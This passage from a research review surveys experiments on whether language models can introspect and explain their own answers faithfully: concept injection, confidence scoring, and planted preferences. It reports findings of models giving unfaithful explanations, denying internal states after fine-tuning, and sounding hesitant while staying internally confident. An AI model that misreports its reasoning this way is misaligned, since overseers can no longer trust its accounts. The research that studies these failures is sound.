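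$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ stands for the normal activations, $h'$ for the altered ones and $\alpha$ for the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey used the same prompt with and without an injection, so the model could not tell from the wording whether there was one.

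A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before naming it. The last condition matters because a model injected with a vector for bread tends to talk about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own words. When the injection was made at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

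The model failed in most trials. When Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, the model denied in one reply that there was an injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Weak injections often had no effect, and very strong ones produced nonsense. The prompt also had to explain the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injection.

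Two controls rule out simple explanations. Injections didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions to which the answer was clearly no, so they don't just make the model say "yes" to everything. Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept without reporting an injected thought. The success rate was still 18%.

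Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to self-explanation. Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally, the model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model said it had meant to say the word. This explanation depended on the model's earlier activations, as a grounded explanation should, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word. A model's explanation can therefore depend on its internal states and still be wrong about why it produced an output.

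### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

A model could detect an injection without having any information about its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested this by repeating the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. The table gives the rates for the best layer in each case, counting only coherent replies.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
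|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen detected an injection but misidentified the concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial information about the content, an injection of "violin" should have led to answers like "guitar" or "music".

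Three further experiments separated detection from identification. In the first, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation beforehand by replacing the model's opening "Ok." with, say, "Bread." Qwen then named the right concept up to 18 percentage points more often, while its detection rate rose by at most 11 points. In the second, they stopped the injection just before the model began its reply. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but for injections in the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. In the third, they measured when guesses appeared in Qwen's reply. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones later, after about 43 words for one layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual, and names the right concept only if the continuing injection pushes it towards that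 word.

They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was. This would seriously limit self-explanation. A heart-disease model with this ability might report that something unusual had influenced its answer, but it would have to guess whether the influence was the patient's age or his cholesterol.

The control questions also show that the evidence is fragile, because a single detection rate measured without them could be far too high. At many layers, an injection made Qwen answer "yes" just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. At one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials with a strong injection, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts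 more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that it detects injections.

### An injected thought or a strange prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, something unusual happened in exactly those trials where the model's activations were altered. A model that could only detect that something was unusual would therefore get a perfect score. To distinguish this ability from detecting altered activations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered only the prompt, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything revolves around sushi".

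Singh and colleagues at first allowed only two answers, "injection" and "no injection". Gemma-3-27B never reported an injection in normal trials and reported one in 11% of trials with a real injection, which resembles Lindsey's result. But it also reported an injection in 49% of trials with a manipulated prompt. This comparison is a little unfair, since the model could not answer that the prompt was strange, so they added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. Llama-3.1-70B gave the following answers with one wording of the question.

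| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, the model answered "injection" and "prompt manipulation" about equally often. It answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so it may have had some ability to tell the two apart. But when the researchers worded the question differently, it mostly answered "injection" whatever they had done, and the other models they tested did no better.

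The choice of layer may matter too. Llama's best results came from injections at one of the first layers, whereas Lindsey's came from much deeper in the network. A concept injected near the input may affect later layers much as an extra word in the prompt would. But Singh and colleagues also tried later layers, and reported the setting in which each model was most accurate. They couldn't test Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations.

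### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that a test must establish two things to count as evidence of introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning that the input alone is not enough to solve the task. They grant that concept injection meets this condition by design. The other is second-order computation, meaning that the model represents facts *about* its own states and does not merely use them.

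Singh and colleagues explain the difference with an analogy from programming. An ordinary program might store a patient's age as 45 and use that number in a calculation. A reflective program can also obtain and act on a description of what it has stored, for example that it holds a number called "age" and that a certain rule uses it. All language models use their activations, as ordinary programs use their stored values. A model that recognises an angry review uses activations that represent anger, and nobody would call this introspection. Singh and colleagues want to know whether models also have something like the reflective program's descriptions.

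Accurate reports can't settle whether a model has access to its own computation. Suppose a simple rule makes a model say "my activations were altered" whenever its activations are unusually large. Because an injection makes them larger, the rule would detect injections reliably, but only in the way a smoke alarm responds to smoke, without representing anything about fire. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation and that a model could pass their three-option experiment without it. They suggest looking for other signs, such as the model also using the signal for other purposes, like lowering its confidence.

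The second condition may be stricter than self-explanation requires. If a heart-disease model reliably cited age when and only when age had driven its answer, a doctor could rely on the explanation even if it came from a mechanism that, like a smoke alarm, detects only one kind of event. But such a mechanism has a narrow range. A rule that detects large activations, for example, can't report that age mattered more than cholesterol. A model that could describe its own states in general would not need a separate mechanism for every possible reason.

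### What happens inside the network

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. They found that the model answers "no" by default when asked whether it detects one. A group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, promotes "no" and is most active when nothing has been injected. Injecting a concept activates many other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. These suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

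To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to their normal activity, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates to the activity seen during an injection, without injecting anything, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25% of trials.

The mechanism is more complicated than a rule that detects large activations. Macar and colleagues found that the size of the injected vector doesn't explain which concepts the model detects. The detection rate also doesn't depend on a single direction in the space of possible activations. If it did, injecting the difference between two concepts, such as "bread minus justice", could trigger detection, but injecting the opposite, "justice minus bread", could not. Among pairs of concepts that the model detects well, both triggered detection in 23% of pairs.

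There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and others to general features of text, such as interjections. The circuit is therefore partly sensitive to content, even though it uses this evidence to choose between "yes" and "no". Naming the concept relies largely on separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results. The circuit Macar and colleagues describe looks like a detector for many kinds of anomaly, but their results don't show whether the network represents the anomaly as a fact about itself.

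The ability to detect injected thoughts depends heavily on training. Before fine-tuning, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Training another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, on examples of good answers did not help. It began to distinguish trials with an injected thought from those without one only after direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one. These pairs didn't have to come from any particular subject.

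But fine-tuning also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which can hide the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction responsible for refusals from Gemma's activations. At a lower injection strength, this raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single list of numbers to add to the activations at all times. Adding it raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, without causing false alarms. They think it mostly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks access to a state.

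### Reporting on an earlier state

Models usually explain an answer after giving it, so they need access to computation that has already finished. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this by injecting a concept only during the first part of a conversation and asking about it in the second. The model could succeed only by using the numbers that the network had stored for the earlier tokens. By default, it reported the injection in 0.3% of trials. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection could work, the rate rose to 39.9%. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can have some information about its earlier computation when it explains itself.

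However, the traces that an injection leaves may be unusually easy to find. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gave an OLMo model nine short sentences, one of which the researchers had altered with an injection. The model had to identify the altered sentence, and guessing would be right 11% of the time. The researchers also trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it gives its answer.

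| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training, random parameters | 37% | Not reported |
| Early in pre-training | 98% | 11% |
| End of pre-training | 99% | 90% |

Early in pre-training, information about which sentence had received the injection was almost perfectly available, but the model couldn't report it. By the end of pre-training it could, without any fine-tuning for conversation. Even the untrained network carried a usable trace of the injection, since any network of this kind passes numbers from earlier tokens to later ones. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a correct report on such a task doesn't necessarily mean that the model has broad access to its computation. Their injections were also very strong, at four times the size of normal activations, and were made at the first layer. When they injected at a slightly later layer, the fully pre-trained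 model found the right sentence only 38% of the time.

### Where the two sides agree

Researchers on both sides accept that altering a model's activations can cause it to report the change correctly, even though the text it reads is the same. They also agree that this ability is unreliable and depends on the wording, the layer and the strength of the change. Lindsey warned that the details in a model's report may be made up, and Lederman and Mahowald have since shown that the concept it names often is. Lindsey also wrote that the experiments don't directly show that a model represents facts about its own states, which is close to Singh and colleagues' main objection.

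The remaining disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Lederman and Mahowald count detecting an anomaly as introspection and conclude that open models seem able to introspect. Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a capacity to inspect and represent one's own states, and find the evidence for that capacity insufficient. They acknowledge that Lindsey never claimed to have shown introspection in this strong sense.

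Neither side has shown that models can report how they ordinarily reach their answers. An injection is a single, artificial disturbance, while Claude reached 95 by two normal routes working together. Its explanation described only part of one of those routes. To test access to ordinary computation, researchers would have to change such a route and check whether the explanation changes too. For example, they could replace the "6 plus 9" features with the "9 plus 9" ones, so that Claude gives a sum ending in 8, and ask how it got its answer. If it still described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the explanation would have come from the text of the question rather than the computation.

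## How sure can a model be of its own explanation?

Claude explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not what the network had done. If a user had asked how confident it was in that explanation, "100%" and "close to 0%" could both have been reasonable answers, depending on what the question meant. Elton wanted every explanation to come with a confidence but gave no way to score it, and later researchers have meant three different things by confidence in an explanation.

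Suppose the heart-disease model answers "no", explains that the normal readings outweigh the chest pain, and adds that it is 80% sure of this explanation. The 80% could be about any of the following:

- **Soundness.** Normal readings are good grounds for ruling out heart disease in such a patient. A cardiologist can judge this without ever seeing the model.
- **Cause.** The normal readings made the model answer "no". Only experiments on the model can test this.
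- **The patient.** His pain comes from, say, a strained muscle and not from his heart. Further medical examination can settle this.

All three can differ. The man may have a strained muscle, the argument from his normal readings may be weak, and the model may have answered "no" because of his age. A doctor who wants to know whether the explanation is faithful needs the model's confidence about what caused its answer.

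### Confidence in theories about the world

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world, as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. One part, the world model, generates theories about what causes what. The other, the inference machine, uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

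The world model weighs each theory $T$ by how simple it is and how well it fits the data $D$:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

Here $\ell(T)$ is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. A theory two bits longer than its rival starts with a quarter of the rival's weight, and it catches up only if it makes the data four times as probable. The inference machine then takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

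Suppose two theories of a patient's illness are equally probable. A drug has an 80% chance of harming him if one theory is true and no chance if the other is, so the system should report a 40% risk. Because both theories fit its training data equally well, an ordinary network could settle on either one and report 80% or 0%. Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence dangerous when much depends on the answer.

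The system would generate explanations of the patient's illness and give each a probability. This resembles what Elton asked for, but the probabilities don't cover the network's own computation. Averaging over every possible theory would take too long, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the result. Bengio and colleagues expect its quick answers to remain mostly uninterpretable. They compare it to a physicist who knows the laws that govern a flowing liquid but can't explain how her brain makes fast guesses about the flow. They plan to put confidence intervals around the network's probabilities, and they want users to be able to ask for increasingly detailed justifications. An interval of 30% to 50% would show the doctor how far off the 40% estimate might be, but not which parts of the patient's file produced it.

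Elton and others want systems to have self-knowledge, while a Scientist AI would have no built-in awareness of its own situation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, aims to keep the system from confusing what people write with what is true. It rewrites each claim in the training text as a statement that a certain source made the claim, and has the system estimate separately whether the claim is true.

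A network's answer is also an event in the world, so a Scientist AI could in principle compare theories of why the heart-disease model answered "no". Like any other outside evaluator of that model, it would need evidence from experiments.

### Scoring confidence about a cause

A model's confidence about a cause can be scored if it makes claims that an experiment can settle. The heart-disease model could output the probability that changing a named factor will flip its answer. The experimenter then changes that factor and runs the model again. Here are three made-up claims about the same patient.

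| Change to the file | Stated probability of a flip | Did the answer flip? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is twenty years older | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| His cholesterol is high | 0.8 | No (0) | 0.64 |
| His pain is typical of heart disease | 0.6 | Yes (1) | 0.16 |

The model's Brier score for these claims is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{(0.9-1)^2 + (0.8-0)^2 + (0.6-1)^2}{3} = \frac{0.81}{3} = 0.27$$

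Stating 0.5 for every claim, which requires no knowledge, would have scored 0.25. The model did slightly worse, mainly because of its confident mistake about cholesterol. Three claims are far too few to judge a model, but with several hundred the experimenter could also measure calibration and discrimination.

The experimenter should choose the changes. A model that chose its own could get a nearly perfect score by picking trivial ones, such as a different file number, and predicting that its answer will stay the same. The experimenter should also change factors that the explanation left out, because omitting a cause may be the most serious error.

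The answer may also vary from run to run. If a change flips the answer in 60% of runs, 0.6 is the right probability to state, but its average Brier score is still 0.24. Repeating each test and comparing the stated probability with the share of runs in which the answer flips avoids penalising the model for this randomness.

Even a very good score would leave some questions unanswered. If two normal readings are each enough for a "no", changing either one alone won't flip the answer, so the experimenter would also have to change them together. A change can also matter without flipping the answer, such as by lowering the probability of "no" from 95% to 55%.

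The score also applies to single claims, but an explanation usually implies several. If the three claims above were independent, the probability that all three are true would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43. So even if a model is fairly confident in each part of its explanation, its own estimates can imply that the whole is more likely wrong than right.

Finally, a good score wouldn't show privileged access, because the model could simulate its answer to the altered file or rely on textbook knowledge about age.

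### Asking for a number or looking for agreement

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) was one of the first attempts to measure confidence in explanations. Three OpenAI models answered mathematical word problems and common-sense questions. They had to explain their answers, either by scoring how important each word of the question was or by reasoning step by step, and state their confidence as a percentage.

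The stated confidence averaged 94.46% and was often exactly 100%, so it was of little use for telling good explanations from bad ones. In one example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the question is how many Steven has. The model correctly answers 28. But its explanation, given with 100% confidence, assigns 60% of the importance to "peaches", 20% each to "Jake" and "Steven", and none to 11 and 17, the numbers needed to work out the answer.

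Confidence also meant different things in the two prompts. For the word scores, it meant certainty that the scores were right, which is close to confidence about the cause. For the reasoning steps, it meant certainty that the reasoning was sound. The average of 94.46% combines both kinds of confidence.

As an alternative, Tanneru and colleagues measured how much a model's explanations agree with one another. They either paraphrased the question ten times or ran the same question five times with some randomness. For word scores, they checked how many of the three most important words kept their rank. For step-by-step reasoning, they counted the steps in each explanation that had a match in the other:

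$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{matched steps in A} + \text{matched steps in B}}{\text{all steps in A} + \text{all steps in B}}$$

If two of the three steps in A have a match in B, and both steps in B have a match in A, the agreement is 4/5, or 0.8.

Tanneru and colleagues report that explanations with higher agreement were more faithful, but the evidence is thin. They compared averages for five sets of questions, so the result shows which sets tend to get faithful explanations but doesn't tell a user which explanation to trust. For the word scores, part of the correlation also comes from the method itself. The faithfulness test replaces the important words with synonyms and checks whether the synonyms get the same ranks, which is much like checking whether the ranks stay the same after a paraphrase.

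The paper also reports that explanations of correct answers agreed more than explanations of wrong ones. In its own significance tests, the difference was significant in 4 of 20 comparisons, all with the older InstructGPT model on mathematics. None of the ten differences for GPT-3.5 was significant.

Agreement also can't reveal an error that a model makes every time, such as citing normal readings when the patient's age determined its answer.

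In *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the structure of explanations as well as their wording. The model lists the sub-questions it would need to answer, answers each one, and links the results into a graph that leads from the question to the final answer. The researchers repeat this several times and calculate how many edits would turn one graph into another, taking the meaning of each part into account. If two explanations both end in "no", but one relies on the blood pressure and the other on the heart trace, their graphs will differ even though their answers agree.

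This gives more detail about where explanations vary, but the score applies to the question, not to any one explanation. It can show that the model gives many different reasons for this patient's diagnosis, but not which reason is right. The model also builds the graph in response to separate instructions, so the graph may not match how the model originally reached the answer.

Agreement is easier to evaluate when researchers know the truth about a model's internal state. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used models that had learned to hide a word, such as "blue", and never wrote it. A second model, called an activation oracle, received the first model's activations and had to name the word. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on the oracle.

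All four oracles gave useless numbers when the researchers asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair of samples, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. When the researchers asked the same question twenty times, the right answer came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%. For free-text answers, this agreement between samples gave the best-calibrated confidence. Having the oracle score each of 20 candidate words raised its accuracy, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers better than with any other method.

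The oracles therefore had useful information about their own reliability that the written number didn't include. Torrielli and colleagues recovered some of it by having the oracle choose between five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and reading off the probability it assigned to each. However, the oracles were identifying a word another model had stored, not explaining why a model gave an answer. An auditor of the heart-disease model could offer the 13 features in the patient's file as candidate causes, but would still need experiments to find out which ones were actual causes.

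### What a coverage guarantee covers

A more formal method guarantees that an explanation will include a certain share of what it should. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Li and Huai, 2025) applies it to medical exam questions. The model gives each word of a question an importance score between 0 and 1. The explanation consists of all words that score at least $1-\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ adds words.

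To choose $\lambda$, the researchers use questions for which human annotators have marked the essential words. If the annotators marked four words and the explanation contains three of them, the loss is 0.25. They pick the smallest $\lambda$ for which the average loss on $n$ such questions is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable average loss. The theorem guarantees that the expected loss on a new question is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.45$, explanations will contain at least 55% of the marked words on average. The new question must be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which roughly means it comes from the same source. A second version of the method allows for a limited number of words that someone has replaced with synonyms.

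In the experiments, the loss stayed within the limit. For example, it was 0.44 on one set of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On another set, the explanations averaged 2.99 words. The guarantee allows nearly half the marked words to be missing on average, and a particular explanation could miss all of them, so it is weaker than Li and Huai's conclusion that fewer than three words can give users correct explanations. They also tested $\alpha = 0.8$, which guarantees only 20% of the marked words on average.

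The guarantee holds no matter how bad the importance scores are. With random scores, the method would still satisfy it by including about 55% of all the words, so explanation length is a better sign of whether the scores contain any information.

More importantly, the theorem guarantees agreement with the annotators, who marked the words that matter medically. The guarantee would still hold if the model listed the right medical words but had based its answer on a quirk in the phrasing. The same mathematics could work for the causes of an answer if researchers replaced the annotators' marks with the words that experiments show influenced the model, though that would require many experiments for every question.

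### Confidence that went with better explanations

The most encouraging result comes from an appendix to Mayne and colleagues' study of 18 models. Each model rated its confidence as high, medium or low when it gave its answer and explanation. The researchers then compared how much the explanations at each confidence level helped observers predict the model's answers about similar cases. The table pools all models and observers. The normalized gain is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed, calculated from the published accuracies.

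| Stated confidence | Predictions | Observers' accuracy without explanation | Gain from explanation | Normalized gain | Model's own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 161,265 | 67.4% | 11.9 points | 37% | 57.3% |
| Medium | 229,999 | 68.6% | 10.2 points | 32% | 58.1% |
| Low | 7,862 | 59.4% | 4.5 points | 11% | 67.8% |

When the model was more confident, its explanations were more informative but its answers were no more accurate. This makes sense if a model sometimes applies a clear but bad rule. For example, a model that answers "yes" for every patient over 55 could have high confidence, describe its rule well, and be wrong about many patients.

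The results for individual models are less uniform. The table gives the gain in percentage points. A dash means fewer than ten cases.

| Model | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.8 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.2 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.3 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 13.5 | 9.1 | 20.0 |
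| GPT-5 mini | 11.8 | 8.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5 | 9.1 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.4 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.5 | 11.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.7 | 12.1 | −4.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 12.8 | – |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 6.8 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 7.7 | 5.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.2 | 10.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.2 | 11.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.4 | 12.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 13.5 | 13.8 | – |

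All eight proprietary models had a larger gain at high confidence than at medium. Among the open models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 8B clearly showed the opposite, and for four other Qwen models the two gains differed by less than one point. The figures for low confidence are unreliable because models chose it in only about 2% of cases.

Even the proprietary models' results warrant caution. Their confidence ratings were not specifically about the explanations, so these models may explain themselves better when they are sure of their answers. Mayne and colleagues also split the results by model but not by subject, and explanations helped far more with diabetes than with moral dilemmas. If the models chose "high" more often for diabetes, the pattern could appear even if their confidence didn't help identify which diabetes explanations to trust. The three confidence labels also aren't probabilities,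 so nobody can check whether they are calibrated.

Models also rarely mention doubts about their reasons in their explanations. Mayne and colleagues argue that when a faithful model answers the same question inconsistently, its explanation should mention the inconsistency, but they report never seeing one that did. GPT-5.2 came close when it wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily.

A detailed explanation is not a sign of good judgment. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, found that stated confidence was a useless or misleading guide to correctness for five of them. The model that diagnosed its own mistakes in the most detail was also the least accurate and the most confident when it judged the answers blind.

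### Reports that change with the wording

If a model's confidence reflects something real about its explanation, irrelevant wording shouldn't change that confidence. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, ran a similar test on a different kind of self-report. Four frontier models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason, and they rated their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool described as resetting their "processing state" and relieving strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

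After using the tool, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was still impossible. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. Models choose when to use the tool, so they might have used it when their distress peaked, and their ratings might have fallen anyway. To check this, Szeider gave models in other runs a neutral tool that reported the system's status.

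| Model | Change after the "relief" tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The tool's description alone was enough to produce the effect, even when the message afterwards was neutral. In another condition, Szeider told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress on the task. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool, while Claude stopped using it.

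Szeider considers two interpretations of the reports. They may be unfaithful, with the models writing what fits the story. Or the description may change the model's internal state, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, in which case the reports could be faithful. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to progress on the task.

The experiment is less damaging to self-explanation than the paper's title suggests. The models rated their own state, not their progress, except in the condition with the extra instruction. A tool presented as resetting that state gives them some reason to expect a change, even if it resets nothing. Szeider didn't test confidence, but suggests doing so with an empty message such as "calibration complete".

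Such a test could better distinguish the two interpretations when the confidence is about a cause. Suppose the heart-disease model gives a 60% probability that making the patient older would flip its answer, and 90% after reading "calibration complete". The experimenter can measure how often the answer flips with and without the message. If the rate stays at 60%, the message changed only the report. If it rises to 90%, the message changed how the model decides, and both reports were accurate.

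### Hesitant words and internal confidence

Models also express confidence through their choice of words. A user who reads "Wait, maybe I should double-check this" in a chain of thought may conclude that the model is unsure. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether such language matches the model's internal confidence at each step of its reasoning. They had another model rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and estimated internal confidence in three ways:

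- from the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each point
- from token probabilities combined with the network's activations and its confidence in earlier steps
- from ten continuations of the reasoning up to that step, by counting how many agreed with what the model had written

The match for a step $s$ is

$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

where $D$ is decisiveness and $C$ internal confidence. If a step sounds 95% certain and the internal confidence is 60%, the match is 0.65.

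Reasoning models typically scored between 0.64 and 0.78 overall. These scores overstate how closely the confidence a model expresses tracks its internal confidence, because a model that always sounds 70% certain would score well if its internal confidence stayed near 70%, even if the two never rose and fell together. The scales are also partly arbitrary, since one estimate is a score divided by 8 and capped at 1. Correlations avoid both problems, and across individual steps they were only 0.45, 0.21 and 0.16 for the three estimates, in the order listed.

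The estimates also disagreed with each other, so a model may have no single internal confidence to report. On a set of very hard exam questions, three methods put the average internal confidence of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, at 61%, 82% and 70%. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly.

Gani and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning training by comparing two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of thought. The table gives results for graduate-level science questions, using the estimate that includes activations.

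| Model | How decisive it sounds | Internal confidence | Overall match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Same model after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Same model after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

After the training, both models wrote far more hesitations and self-corrections, but their internal confidence rose slightly. They had apparently learned to write more cautiously without becoming less confident.

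The study compares the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning steps with its internal confidence in them. It doesn't test whether those steps caused the answer, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the chain of thought is a faithful explanation. When the researchers told models that they had good access to their own confidence and should express it accurately, the models answered more questions correctly, but the match hardly changed.

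## Can a model be trained to explain itself faithfully?

Telling models to express their confidence accurately made little difference, so developers may have to train them to report on themselves. Training needs examples of correct reports, but nobody knows the true reasons behind most of a model's decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing the reasons and instilling them in the model.

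### Planted preferences

They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option $x$ with the higher score

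$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ its value on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for size and −80 for ceiling height, and two flats are otherwise the same. Flat A has values of 0.9 and 0.8, so it scores 54 − 64 = −10. Flat B has values of 0.5 and 0.2, so it scores 30 − 16 = 14, and Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the lower ceiling.

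The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models choose between new options and estimated from these choices which weights they were using. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighted each attribute. Common sense doesn't help with this question, because Macbeth, for example, is as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.

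In a second round of training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used and weights planted | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
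| Weights used and guesses by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The models could therefore partly report preferences that they had only learned to act on. At a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and at 0.74 they account for about 55%. The highest correlation that researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning to use the scale. A model whose choices strongly favor low prices might report a weight of 80 for price when the correct answer is −80. Training on examples of correct reports would fix that mistake without giving the model any new information about how it makes choices.

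Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. A model that learned to choose like Macbeth may have learned, as a side effect, to say that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. Singh and colleagues note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge, without the model monitoring its decision as it happens. Such a report could be faithful but ungrounded, because the process that produces the choices would play no part in the report.

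### Accurate choices before accurate reports

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the reports are grounded. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models. They kept each model's original parameters fixed and trained a small added set, called an adapter.

Models of every size learned to choose according to the planted weights, which had correlations of about 0.9 with the weights the models used. Their reports were much less accurate. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the weights they used and the weights they reported were negatively correlated, which the researchers can't fully explain. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The researchers then adjusted its training settings and compared two stages of the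 same run.

| Training steps | Weights planted and used | Weights used and reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between these stages, the model's choices improved only a little, but its reports went from nearly useless to accurate, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the reports depend on where the network stores the preferences. A mechanism in layer 20 can't use information that the network only adds in layer 30. So if certain layers can already put preferences into words, the new preferences have to be available by the time those layers run.

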